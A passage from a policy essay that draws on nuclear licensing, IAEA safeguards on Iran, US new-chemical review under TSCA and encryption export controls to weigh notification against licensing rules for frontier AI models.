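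An AI law could follow the same pattern by having officials examine the few companies that develop frontier models and require little of the thousands that use them. This works for gauges because the radioactive source stays sealed inside the device that officials assessed. Customers can change an AI model, however, after its developer has tested it.

In May 2026 the NRC proposed letting some users of radioactive material register instead of applying for a specific licence. Users of portable gauges, and some hospitals and clinics that use radioactive material for diagnosis, could choose a "standard general license". They would register, pay a fee and certify that they understood the rules. Anyone who wanted to work differently could still apply for a specific licence. The NRC had until 23 November 2026 to issue its final rules, under a presidential order to rewrite its regulations.

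The NRC estimates that this and the other changes in the proposal would save industry, the states and the agency a net $2,987,000, or only about $130 for each of the roughly 22,700 licensees. The estimate leaves out any firm that never applied because the process deterred it.

### What countries tell the IAEA

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to make them, and each signs a safeguards agreement that lets the IAEA check. IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report on Iran, lists what that country must provide:

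- accounts of its nuclear material;
- design information about the places that handle it;
- access for inspectors to verify both.

The accounts work like a warehouse's stock records. Inspectors compare what should be in a plant with what they find there:

Material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)

Small discrepancies are normal because no measurement is perfect. To decide how large a loss would matter, the IAEA uses the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which a country might be able to make one bomb. The main figures are:

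- 8 kg of plutonium;
- 8 kg of uranium-233;
- 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, in uranium enriched to 20% or more;
- 75 kg of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to less than 20%.

In June 2025 the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%.

Significant quantities = (440.9 kg × 0.60) ÷ 25 kg ≈ 10.6

Kiprinform's *IAEA urges Iran to allow inspections of all nuclear sites* reports the same result, saying the uranium would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further.

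Countries have to account for much smaller amounts than a significant quantity. Inspectors use the significant quantity to decide how thoroughly and how often to inspect. For highly enriched uranium, they aim to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). AI laws mostly use a compute threshold to decide who has to report. Legislators could instead ask for a short notice above a low threshold and reserve close examination for models above a higher one.

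The IAEA cannot forbid a facility. If it cannot verify a country's declarations, its board can report the country to the UN Security Council, which can order the country to halt nuclear activities. In 2006, the Security Council told Iran to halt certain nuclear activities, and it later imposed sanctions when Iran did not.

### When a country must declare a new facility

Code 3.1, a clause in the technical arrangements that accompany a safeguards agreement, sets out when a country must tell the IAEA about a new facility. The 1976 version required a report "normally" no later than 180 days before nuclear material first arrived, when the building might be nearly complete. The Carnegie Endowment explains that this left the IAEA too little time to prepare its inspections, so the agency rewrote the clause in the early 1990s. Under the modified Code 3.1, a country must send design information as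 soon as it decides to build a facility or authorises construction, whichever comes first, and then supply more detail as the design develops.

Iran accepted the modified version in February 2003, shortly after outsiders discovered its enrichment plant at Natanz. In 2007 it said it would return to the 1976 version because its parliament had never ratified the change. In September 2009 it told the IAEA about another enrichment plant, at Fordow, and said construction had begun in 2007. Iran did not expect the plant to operate until 2011, so the notice was early under the 1976 version and about two years late under the modified one.

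Iran stopped applying the modified code again in February 2021. According to FDD (2024), a Washington think tank that takes a hard line on Iran, Iran's position is that only the six-month rule applies. The IAEA replies that the modified code is a legal obligation, and that Iran is the only country with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive safeguards agreement that doesn't follow it. The IAEA has the stronger case, because Iran agreed to the change in an exchange of letters and, as the Carnegie Endowment notes, such arrangements don't need ratification. But the agency still lacks early designs for reactors that Iran has publicly announced.

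Legislators writing AI rules can similarly require notice before a training run starts or after the model is finished. The table uses the company from the earlier example, which releases its model on 1 June 2027.

| Event that triggers the notice | Date | Days before release |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to train | 4 January | 148 |
| Last day for the EU notice | 18 January | 134 |
| Start of training | 1 February | 120 |
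| End of training | 2 May | 30 |
| Release | 1 June | 0 |

A notice required 180 days before release would have been due on 3 December 2026, a month before the company had made any decision. AI projects move so quickly that even the IAEA's older, more relaxed deadline would be impossible to meet. If officials need time to find specialists and prepare tests, they have to hear about the model around the time of the decision. If the company notified them only once the model was finished, they would have a month, and the company might already be using the model internally during that time.

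Early notice would require AI developers to report some training runs that never take place. This is less of a problem for enrichment plants, because the decision to build one involves a site, a budget and usually a formal authorisation, whereas a developer can change its plans for a training run in an afternoon. The modified code suggests a sensible compromise, which is to ask for very little at the start and more as the project takes shape. A first notice might give only the expected amount of computation, the start date and a contact, with security measures and test results to follow.

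### A declared plant that inspectors have never seen

Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. The IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that morning. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Without an inspection, the IAEA had learned little more from the declaration than the plant's name.

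Iran blames the Israeli and American attacks, and told the IAEA in February 2026 that normal inspections had become "legally untenable and materially impracticable". This argument is serious for sites in ruins but less convincing for undamaged ones, because by June inspectors had seen only the Bushehr power station. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) says the agency's board voted 23 to 3 in September to report Iran to the Security Council, but that Russia and China, which can veto action there, opposed the move.

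A government that requires notification from a company on its own territory is in a much stronger position than the IAEA, because it can fine the company, demand documents and send investigators without a vote among rival powers. The Isfahan case is therefore mainly a warning about an international AI agreement. But it also shows that a notice is of little use by itself. If an AI registry recorded a model's name but officials had no right to ask where the company trained it or to check the answers, they would be in much the same position as the IAEA.

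The IAEA also has trouble keeping information confidential. Iran's agreement bars the agency from sharing what it learns, except for specific information that its board or staff need. Yet Reuters quoted the confidential November report on the day the agency sent it to member states. The report was a summary for governments rather than plant designs, but AI developers who worry about leaks from official filings could reasonably cite this case.

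### Regulation and the cost of reactors

Opponents of AI licensing often cite nuclear power as a warning, because American reactors became far more expensive as regulation increased. But economists and engineers disagree about how much of the rise in cost was due to regulation.

*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) compiles the "overnight" costs of 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those ever built. The overnight cost is what a reactor would cost if it were built overnight, with no interest to pay. Costs rose rapidly in the United States, rose more slowly in many other countries, and fell in some countries and periods. The paper concludes that nuclear technology has "no inherent cost escalation trend".

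They did not estimate how much of the American increase was due to regulation. In the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, Nordhaus emphasises the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, which happened while about a third of the American fleet was under construction. The delays and costs of those plants then increased dramatically. The institute supports nuclear power, and the timing alone does not show how much of the increase came from new safety rules rather than high interest rates, weak demand for electricity or poor management. The international comparison is more useful because all seven governments controlled who could build a reactor, so the need for official permission cannot by itself explain why American costs rose so much faster.

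Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, objected that the study had chosen its data selectively, ignored problems with the French figures and left out interest. They did not give a figure for regulation either. Their complaint about interest is especially relevant to regulation, because a long wait for officials may add interest but little to the overnight cost, which excludes it.

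Cost with interest = $5 billion × (e^(0.07 × years) − 1) ÷ (0.07 × years)

| Construction time | Overnight cost | Cost with interest |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $5 billion | about $6.0 billion |
| 10 years | $5 billion | about $7.2 billion |

A five-year delay adds about $1.25 billion, which is not included in the overnight cost. If regulators caused the delay, a study of overnight costs would leave out that part of the regulatory burden.

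In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, the MIT team of Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) found that more than half of the increase in the cost of building American nuclear plants between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs, such as supervising workers, rather than reactor hardware. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety regulation explained only part of that rise. MIT News reported that later plants of a given design also cost more than the first, although builders normally expect to save money with practice.

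Regulation can raise soft costs, as when a new safety rule requires more inspectors and paperwork on a building site. Soft costs can also rise without any change in the law, as when a badly run project needs more supervisors. The MIT study gives good grounds for rejecting the claim that regulation explains the whole increase, but it does not show that regulation played no part.

Even a precise estimate would be more useful to AI legislators for judging licensing than notification. Some of the most expensive regulatory changes came when plants were half built, and forced builders to redo work. AI developers could face similar rework if a law made them change a model's design or safeguards in the middle of training, but not if they only had to report the training.

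### The licensing reforms of 2024 to 2026

Congress and the White House have since tried to speed up reactor licensing without abolishing it. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the NRC to review applications more efficiently, create an expedited process and prepare for very small reactors, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026). In May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to rewrite its regulations within 18 months. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) gives an 18-month deadline for deciding whether a company may build and operate a new reactor. The deadline for deciding whether an existing reactor may keep running is 12 months, according to Power Magazine.

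The main changes for reactors so far are:

- **A new licensing route, Part 53.** The older rules assumed reactors cooled by ordinary water, so companies with other designs had to request exemptions. NRC says they can now avoid this.
- **Simpler compulsory hearings.** The NRC must hold a hearing on some applications even if nobody objects. Since 15 May 2026 it has had more freedom over how to conduct them, under NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026).
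- **Reuse of government test data.** Since October 2026, companies have been able to rely on results from demonstration reactors run with the Energy and Defense Departments.
- **Deadlines for disputes.** For contested cases that begin on or after 3 December 2026, National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) describes three tracks. The most complex cases usually follow an 18-month schedule, and simpler ones go faster.

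Even if the NRC misses one of the new deadlines, a company can't build until it has the licence. Trump's order tells the NRC to enforce the deadlines by capping the hourly fees it charges applicants, so a late decision can cost the agency money. The American drug law of 1938, by contrast, worked as a notification with a waiting period, so a company could sell its medicine if officials ran out of time.

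The NRC has to speed up its reviews while losing staff, whereas the FDA's reviews became faster in the 1990s after companies began paying for more reviewers. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reports that the White House's 2027 budget proposal would cut nearly 200 more full-time jobs. Bradley Crowell, an NRC commissioner, told Congress in May that the agency had lost its "most experienced folks". Critics of the October rule fear that it will weaken independent civilian review, although the NRC says it will still examine each application itself and has not lowered its safety standards.

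These reforms are too recent for researchers to tell whether faster licensing makes reactors cheaper. The finished plants they need to compare are years away.

### Uranium, model weights and computing clusters

The strongest objection to comparing AI with nuclear material is that uranium is scarce and physical, whereas anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them. Stealing 25 kg of uranium from a plant leaves its closing stock 25 kg short, but copying a model leaves the original in place. The inspectors' equation would still give zero, so even a perfect inventory of the developer's files would not reveal the theft.

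*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, but no comparable method can reliably detect a harmful AI system in advance. According to the paper, research into the inner workings of neural networks is too immature to provide evidence that experts would generally accept.

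Thresholds also last longer in nuclear law. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends on physics, so the IAEA has kept its 8 kg figure for decades. A compute threshold becomes outdated much sooner, because developers find ways to get the same ability from less computation.

Supporters of the comparison reply that governments can monitor the computers instead of the weights. Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, which companies must buy, house, power and cool. Officials can count the chips, and one moved to another building would be missing from the count, just as stolen uranium would be. The 2024 American proposal took this approach by asking for reports on large clusters.

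In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker finds several similarities between verifying nuclear arms control and verifying AI treaties. Both involve checking companies as well as governments, protecting secrets, dealing with well-funded opponents and tracking items with peaceful and military uses across a whole country. For AI that depends on thousands of specialised chips, he concludes that governments could reduce the difficulties to a level that nuclear arms control has managed before. They would first have to develop secure, affordable ways to check what the hardware had been doing without exposing companies' secrets, and set up an early, incomplete system that they could expand quickly.

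Those preparations are demanding. An inspector can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but cannot tell by looking at a chip whether it was used to train a model that designs weapons or one that translates text. Baker also thinks governments are less likely to accept expensive checks on AI while they treat its security risks as a relatively low priority.

Monitoring clusters is most useful before and during training. Once a model exists, someone can run a stolen copy on far fewer chips than its developer needed to train it, and those chips may be in a country that reports nothing. A government that relied on monitoring clusters would therefore want to hear about a training run before it began, while the chips were still in one place and there were no weights to copy. The IAEA moved its deadline earlier for the same reason.

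## New chemicals: a 90-day notice that became a review

Until 2016, a company could start making a new chemical in the United States 90 days after notifying the Environmental Protection Agency, unless the agency stepped in. Congress changed the law that year, and a company must now wait until the agency reaches a finding, even if that takes years.

### What a company files

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 covers most industrial chemicals, from solvents and coatings to the materials in computer chips. Drugs and pesticides come under other laws. Section 5 requires a company to send EPA a premanufacture notice at least 90 days before it makes or imports a chemical that isn't on the agency's inventory. Companies filed 40,151 of these notices between 1979 and June 2016, according to EPA's *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016*. The notice covers:

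- the chemical's identity and structure;
- its intended uses and expected production volume;
- its by-products and how the company will dispose of it;
- how many workers will come into contact with it;
- any test results on health or the environment that the company already has.

The law doesn't require companies to run tests before they file. Biden's AI reporting rule didn't require red-teaming either. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported EPA's estimate that only about 15% of notices included health or safety test data. For the rest, officials had to predict a chemical's toxicity from molecules with a similar structure.

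According to GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023), the original law let a company begin production after 90 days unless EPA had found an unreasonable risk and acted on it. EPA could take up to 90 more days for good cause. It could also order a company to wait until it supplied more data, but only after finding that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that many people would be exposed to it. EPA often needed the missing tests to show the risk.

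This was notification with a waiting period. According to EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*, the agency issued formal determinations for about 20% of submissions before 2016 and "dropped" the other 80% from review, allowing them to go to market. Officials normally screened a notice before dropping it, but EPA didn't have to justify in writing why each chemical was safe enough, and a company could go ahead even if officials had run out of time.

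### What Congress changed in 2016

The 2016 amendments passed with support from both parties. The American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade association, also backed them, partly because they limited the states' power to write their own chemical rules. EPA now has to make a determination on every notice before production starts, with one of three broad results:

- the company can go ahead without restrictions because the chemical is unlikely to pose an unreasonable risk;
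- the company can go ahead under an order that, for example, limits production or requires tests;
- the company can't go ahead until it supplies more information, or can't go ahead at all.

The 90-day deadline is still in the law. If EPA misses it, EPA must refund the filing fee, but the company has to keep waiting for its decision. Congress had made a similar change to drug law in 1962.

EPA says it almost never misses the deadline, because companies nearly always agree to pause the review period. It searched six years of records for reviews that ran over without such an agreement and found 22, which it attributed to data-entry errors. A company can refuse a pause, but it then risks a restrictive decision from officials who don't have all the information they want.

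A hypothetical company invents a solvent for cleaning metal parts and files its notice on 1 March 2010. The table compares this case with what would have happened if the company had invented the solvent ten years later.

| | Filed 1 March 2010 | Filed 1 March 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Filing fee for a large company | $2,500 | $16,000 |
| End of the 90 days | 30 May 2010 | 30 May 2020 |
| If EPA has not acted by then | Production can begin | The company must keep waiting |
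| What usually happened | EPA dropped about 80% of notices from review | 70% of the reviews EPA finished that year had taken more than 180 days |

The review of the 2020 solvent could have taken much longer than 180 days. GAO found that, as of May 2022, EPA still had not finished reviewing 27% of the premanufacture notices it received in 2020.

### The numbers before and after

From fiscal year 2010 to 2015, companies filed an average of 617 premanufacture notices a year. The table covers the period after the amendments. The restricted share covers all determinations on new chemicals, microbes and significant new uses, excluding notices that companies withdrew. The last column comes from GAO and uses calendar years.

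| Year | Premanufacture notices filed | Share of determinations with restrictions | Share of reviews finished within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 416 | 78% | 7% |
| 2018 | 371 | 78% | 3% |
| 2019 | 178 | 23% | 14% |
| 2020 | 174 | 34% | 8% |
| 2021 | 196 | 42% | 6% |
| 2022 | 192 | 71% | 0% (to mid-May) |
| 2023 | 169 | 81% | – |
| 2024 | 167 | 78% | – |

Before 2016, EPA can't have restricted much more than 20% of new chemicals, since it made formal determinations on only about 20% of submissions. Since then the restricted share has ranged from 23% to 81% under the same statute, so officials' interpretation has probably mattered a great deal. Richard Engler, a chemist who spoke for an industry coalition at a Senate hearing in March 2026, said that vague phrases such as "may present unreasonable risk" had led EPA to restrict the vast majority of new chemicals, according to National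 Law Review's *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review* (2026). The 2019 figure shows that officials could also read those phrases much more leniently.

EPA rarely refuses a chemical outright. According to GAO, it did not permanently prohibit any chemical submitted in a premanufacture notice between June 2016 and May 2022. But companies withdrew 380 notices of various kinds during that period, some probably because they expected a bad result or were tired of waiting. The number of formal refusals is therefore a poor measure of how many chemicals the system kept off the market.

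The backlog has barely changed in the past two years. EPA had 436 notices pending on 1 July 2025, of which 145 were waiting for the company to supply information or sign an order. It completed 216 in the 2024 fiscal year, including withdrawals.

Time to clear the backlog = 436 ÷ 216 ≈ 2 years

That assumes no company files anything new in the meantime. By 28 May 2026 the number pending had reached 453, and 307 of those had been under review for more than a year, according to the American Chemistry Council's *The TSCA Backlog* (2026). The association has an interest in drawing attention to delays, but its total is close to EPA's figure from the year before.

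### Staff and unfinished paperwork

The amendments increased the number of formal determinations about fivefold, while EPA's budget requests for the programme stayed roughly level until 2023. In fiscal year 2022, the office that administers the law had the equivalent of 305 full-time staff and estimated that it needed 374. In June 2022, Michal Freedhoff, who then ran chemical safety at EPA, told Congress that the new chemicals division had only two human health assessors.

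GAO partly blamed poor workforce planning. EPA agreed to plan better but said planning would be "all but useless" without enough money. Money alone may not be enough, because new assessors need long training before they can review chemicals by themselves.

Companies cause some of the delay too. EPA studied 94 reviews in which it had to revise its assessment after the company sent more information, and found that the extra work could add months. For instance, a change in planned production volume can alter how much of a chemical the agency expects to reach the environment. In a later rule, EPA sought more complete notices at the start so that officials would have less to redo.

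Companies that want to make certain genetically engineered microbes for industry file a similar notice under the same section. The same 90-day deadline applies, and the company must also wait for a finding. EPA finished between 73% and 97% of these reviews on time in each year from 2017 to 2021. It completed at most a few dozen a year, and the microbes may have been easier to assess than the chemicals. Still, a duty to wait for a finding doesn't have to cause long delays if the agency can keep up.

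The staff shortage has probably worsened. Freedhoff, by then an adviser at a law firm, told the 2026 hearing that about a quarter of EPA's staff had left in the past year. Some of the agency's researchers have moved to the chemical safety office to help with backlogged assessments, according to National Law Review's *Recent Federal Developments for October 2026* (2026).

### Whether the notice reduced the number of new chemicals

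Nobody had to report new chemicals before 1979, so there is no earlier official count to show whether the original notice reduced their number. Nicholas Ashford and George Heaton considered the early evidence in *Regulation and Technological Innovation in the Chemical Industry* (1983). They argued that regulation can change the kind of chemicals companies develop as well as the number, so a fall in new products isn't enough to show that a rule did harm. A strict limit on an old chemical, for example, can create a market for a safer substitute. But they wrote only about four years after the first notices, too early to measure a lasting effect.

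Europe required more data. From 1981, a company generally had to submit a basic set of test results before selling a new substance there. In 2001 the European Commission counted about 2,700 new substances since the system began, or roughly 135 a year. American companies filed an average of more than 1,000 notices a year between 1979 and 2016. This comparison exaggerates the effect of the tests, because the American total includes polymers, most of which Europe exempted, and chemicals that companies never made. Still, the Commission accepted that its rules had discouraged research, because a company could keep selling an old, untested substance but had to pay to test a new one.

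After the 2016 amendments, filings in the United States fell by about a third from their earlier average in 2017, then halved between 2018 and 2019. The fee rose from $2,500 to $16,000 in October 2018, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Tracking Progress* (2023). This may explain much of the second fall, but not the first. An extra $13,500 would mainly deter filings for chemicals that companies expected to earn little from or might never make. Companies had another reason to hold back in 2019, because EPA had finished only 3% of its reviews within 90 days in 2018.

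A better measure of new chemicals is the number of notices that companies send when they start production. These notices fell by 59%, from an average of 257 a year in 2017–18 to 105 in 2023–24. The earlier figure probably includes some notices for chemicals that EPA had cleared under the old law, which would make the fall look larger than it was.

Applications for the low-volume exemption also fell, from 395 in 2017 to 234 in 2024, so the decline does not appear to come from companies switching to that route. The exemption allows a company to make up to 10,000 kg of a chemical a year after a shorter review. The evidence suggests that new rules, slow reviews and higher fees together reduced the number of new chemicals, but it isn't enough to determine how much each contributed.

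### Safer substitutes and missing data

Trade groups told GAO that delays reduce research spending and keep out new chemicals that are typically safer than the ones they would replace. Freedhoff partly agreed in 2022, saying that slow reviews had delayed new chemicals, which companies sometimes designed to replace riskier ones. In a later GAO study, manufacturers complained that the delays harmed customer relations and gave existing chemicals an advantage over new ones (JD Supra's *GAO Recommends EPA’s New Chemicals Program Develop a Systematic Process*). A factory that can't buy a new solvent will usually keep using its old one, which may never have been reviewed.

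The industry and its supporters also argue that companies launch their products abroad instead. Senator Kevin Cramer, a Republican, told the March hearing that companies were moving investment to places like Europe and China, according to The New Lede's *Senate GOP backs speedier chemical reviews; Dems cite health risks*. Under Europe's REACH rules, a company that makes a tonne or more of a substance a year must normally register it with more safety data than an American notice requires, but it can generally begin production three weeks after filing if the European agency raises no objection. Some companies may reasonably prefer to submit more data if they can then expect a predictable answer.

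The evidence for this claim comes mostly from politicians and companies with a stake in the law. Energy prices, subsidies and the location of customers also affect where companies choose to launch. Researchers could test the claim by counting the chemicals that companies registered in Europe before filing an American notice, and checking whether the number rose after 2016.

Health advocates reply that the old default let companies sell chemicals that officials knew very little about. An environmental health group told GAO that speed is the wrong measure of success because Congress wanted thorough reviews. It added that companies could reduce delays by sending complete information at the start. Joanna Slaney of the Environmental Defense Fund warned that weaker rules would bring more chemicals to market without a proper review. In The New Lede's *House Republicans move to roll back key protections*,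 she gave the example of PFAS, long-lasting compounds found in products such as firefighting foam.

The advocates' argument is strongest for chemicals of that kind, because a company can stop selling them but can't remove them from rivers and drinking water, while the industry's is strongest when a new chemical would replace one known to be hazardous. In both cases, the law doesn't let the company go ahead if the regulator fails to respond.

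### Proposals to change the law again

House Republicans released a draft bill in January 2026 that would prioritize substitutes for more harmful chemicals and fast-track those that certain other countries had approved. The Senate draft, released in February, focused on new chemicals. It would change the standard from "will not present any unreasonable risk" to "is not likely to present an unreasonable risk", according to The New Lede's *Senate Republicans draft bill aimed to speed up new chemical reviews*. It would also exempt some chemicals with low production or low expected releases.

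Freedhoff supported parts of the Senate draft, such as quicker reviews for chemicals very similar to ones EPA had already assessed. But she said that other parts would let some chemicals onto the market without any review, and that EPA couldn't carry out the changes without more resources. In August, more than 30 scientists and health advocates urged the Senate not to weaken the law, as SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026) reports.

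With the midterm elections approaching, Congress put off changing the law. It extended EPA's power to charge fees only until 11 December 2026, according to National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026).

### What silence would mean for an AI office

The history of the chemical notice supports the fear that a waiting period can become an approval requirement, though the change took 40 years and an act of Congress. Congress strengthened a veto that officials already had, as it did with drugs, but the state AI laws give officials no veto. Informal pressure can still delay a release, as it did with GPT-5.6.

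If legislators add a waiting period for AI models, they will have to decide what happens when it ends, including for models that have not been examined. Developers might, for example, submit ten models a year to an office that can examine only six.

| | Silence means yes after 90 days | Silence means no |
|---|---|---|
| Models released each year without a full examination | 4 | 0 |
| Models waiting after three years | None for longer than 90 days | 12, or two years' work |
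| Who bears the cost of too few staff | The public, if an unexamined model is dangerous | Developers and their customers |

Both columns could have the same form and the same official deadline, so a developer that knew only what it had to file could not tell whether it faced a 90-day delay or a two-year one. The choice of default would matter much less if officials had enough staff to examine all ten models on time. If silence meant approval, they could also reduce the danger by examining the riskiest models first, much as EPA used to concentrate on a fifth of its notices.

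An agency can change the legal effect of its silence without a new statute. A company that applied for a low-volume exemption could once begin production after 30 days if EPA hadn't responded. In December 2024, EPA changed its regulations so that companies must wait for its approval. Legislators who want an agency's silence to count as consent for AI models would therefore have to write that into the law and stop the agency from changing it by regulation.

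## Encryption software: export licences replaced by notices

American rules on encryption software became lighter while those on new chemicals became stricter. In the early 1990s a mathematician needed a government licence to publish an encryption program. From January 2000 an email to the government was enough, and since March 2021 most authors haven't needed to send one.

### Why encryption needed a licence

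Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Governments and armies dominated the field for most of its history, but by the 1990s many academics were studying it and businesses needed it to protect electronic communications.

The State Department classed encryption software as a munition. One of its officials explained, in evidence quoted in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), that if foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers could get good encryption, American intelligence agencies would be able to read fewer of their messages. The danger was that the government would lose information, rather than that the software would injure anyone directly.

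Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method he called Snuffle. He had described it in an academic paper, in a program, and in English instructions that repeated the program step by step. The State Department told him he needed a licence for all three. After he sued in February 1995, it said he could publish the paper without a licence, but not the program or the instructions.

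His lawyers collected statements from other people with similar difficulties. Peter Junger said he had censored his own work for fear of breaking the rules, and Philip Zimmermann had faced a criminal investigation for publishing encryption software on the internet. The statements show that the licence requirement affected individual researchers as well as companies selling abroad, but they came from people who wanted the rules struck down and don't show how much research the rules prevented.

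### The move to the Commerce Department

In November 1996 President Clinton transferred control of non-military encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department. His memorandum in the *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (Clinton, 1996) gives three reasons: people were increasingly using encryption to protect their privacy, the market mattered to the American economy, and Commerce could control exports without harming foreign policy. The instructions printed with Clinton's *Executive Order 13026* (1996) would return encryption products to the munitions list if a new export statute did not allow adequate controls.

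The Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration put the transfer into effect with *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996). The bureau later became the Bureau of Industry and Security, which proposed the AI reporting rule of 2024. Anyone who wanted to publish encryption source code online still needed a licence, and the procedure gave officials wide discretion.

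1. Officials considered each application individually and asked whether the export was "consistent with U.S. national security and foreign policy interests".
2. They had 90 days to decide or refer the application to the President, who had no deadline.
3. A rejected applicant could appeal inside the department, which had to answer "within a reasonable time".
4. The applicant could not ask a court to review the final decision.

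Putting an encryption program on the internet counted as exporting it, unless the author took adequate precautions to keep people abroad from downloading it. Encryption software remained controlled even after it was made public, unlike most other software. Source code could be exported without a licence if it was printed in a book, but not if it was on a floppy disk, and the government reserved the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan into a computer.

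The text released by the White House (1996) also allowed Commerce to consider whether comparable products were available abroad, but did not require it to grant a licence on those grounds. If it refused, an American company could lose the sale to a foreign competitor, and the customer would still get encryption.

### The free-speech objection

Bernstein argued that the licence requirement was a prior restraint, a restriction that blocks speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts are very reluctant to accept such restraints. His argument depended on whether source code, the form of a program that people write and read, counts as speech under the First Amendment.

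Judge Marilyn Patel decided in April 1996 that it did. This was the first ruling of its kind, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. She found the State Department's licensing rules unconstitutional that December and Commerce's version unconstitutional in August 1997, but put her order on hold while the government appealed. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed with her, two to one. It objected that the licence burdened scientific expression, that officials had almost unlimited discretion, and that applicants had too few procedural safeguards.

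Judge Betty Fletcher compared a cryptographer's source code to a mathematician's equations or an economist's graphs, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy*. A computer cannot use source code until another program translates it into object code. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption items* still states the government's position that it controls the software for what it can do, not for any ideas it conveys.

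Both descriptions are accurate, since the same text can teach a reader and, once compiled, run on a machine. That makes the case difficult, and the panel's majority was fragile. According to Internet Library, Judge Myron Bright joined Fletcher because programmers communicate in source code, but he also saw merit in the dissent. The objections to the procedure were easier to defend, because even a judge who thought the government could restrict some encryption programs might object to a licensing process with no final deadline and no access to a court.

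Bernstein's case left no appeals court precedent on whether the Constitution protects the publication of source code. In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion so that a larger group of its judges could rehear the appeal. The government changed its rules before the rehearing, and in April 2000 the court sent the case back to Patel. Bernstein complained that the new rules were still too burdensome, but in 2003 she ruled that he lacked standing, the personal stake required to sue.

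The lawsuit may still have helped to change the policy. The government announced its new approach on 16 September 1999, four months after losing before the panel and two weeks before the court withdrew the opinion. But the government also had commercial reasons. Companies worried that the European Union would let encryption products move freely among its members and certain other countries, and the Commerce Department promised that American exporters would not be at a disadvantage.

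### The rules of January 2000

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) ended the licence requirement for most exports to non-government customers, however strong the encryption. The requirements for companies and authors depended mainly on how widely available their software was.

| Item | Before export | Who could receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly available source code | Send officials its web address or a copy | Anyone |
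| Retail products, such as a general-purpose operating system | One-time review | Anyone, including foreign governments |
| Other finished products | One-time review | Companies and individuals; foreign governments only with a licence |
| Source code that the owner kept private | One-time review | Companies and individuals, with some exceptions |

Exports to seven countries, including Iran and North Korea, were still prohibited. To count as retail, a product had to be widely on sale or made for individual consumers. It also had to need little support from the seller and use encryption that users could not easily change.

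The one-time review was a notification with a waiting period. A company that submitted a complete request on 1 February 2000 could start selling to foreign businesses on 2 March if it had heard nothing. The bureau wrote that it used the reviews to classify products and "not to delay or deny a proposed transaction". But it could pause the 30-day wait if a company had not supplied information, or if the review was "not proceeding in an appropriate fashion", a phrase vague enough to cover many kinds of delay. Later that year the department dropped the wait for exports to the European Union and eight other countries.

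Public source code had no waiting period. Developers could send the email and post the program at the same moment, and people who later used the code did not have to send another email. The bureau estimated that each notice would take five minutes.

The rule barred authors from knowingly exporting their code to the seven prohibited countries, but posting it where anyone could download it did not count as knowing export. If someone in Tehran downloaded the program, its author had not broken the rule. The government still wanted to know where the code was, but it no longer tried to control who obtained it.

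### From emails to almost nothing

The notice system lasted more than 21 years. *Export Controls (EAR) on Open Source Software*, a post on Ashok Nadkarni's blog, reproduces a notice he wrote for a free package for writing programs in the language Tcl. The notice gives his name, a download address and the product's export classification, then lists the encryption components, most of them other people's open-source code. An official could read it in a minute or two and learn where to find the software, but not who was using it or for what.

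In 2011 the government stopped controlling object code whose source code was public. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Publicly Available Mass Market Encryption Software* (2011) says that anyone can download a program once it is public, so ending the controls would "have no effect on export control policy". The same reasoning applied to source code, but authors still had to send emails about it for another ten years.

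That requirement mostly ended on 29 March 2021. According to Sidley's *BIS Loosens Controls on Less Sensitive, Mass Market Encryption Items* (2021), the Commerce Department estimated that the change would reduce notices about publicly available encryption software by 80%. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, writes that the department estimated a 60% reduction in the reports in which companies classify their own products. Some mass-market components also no longer needed a review before export.

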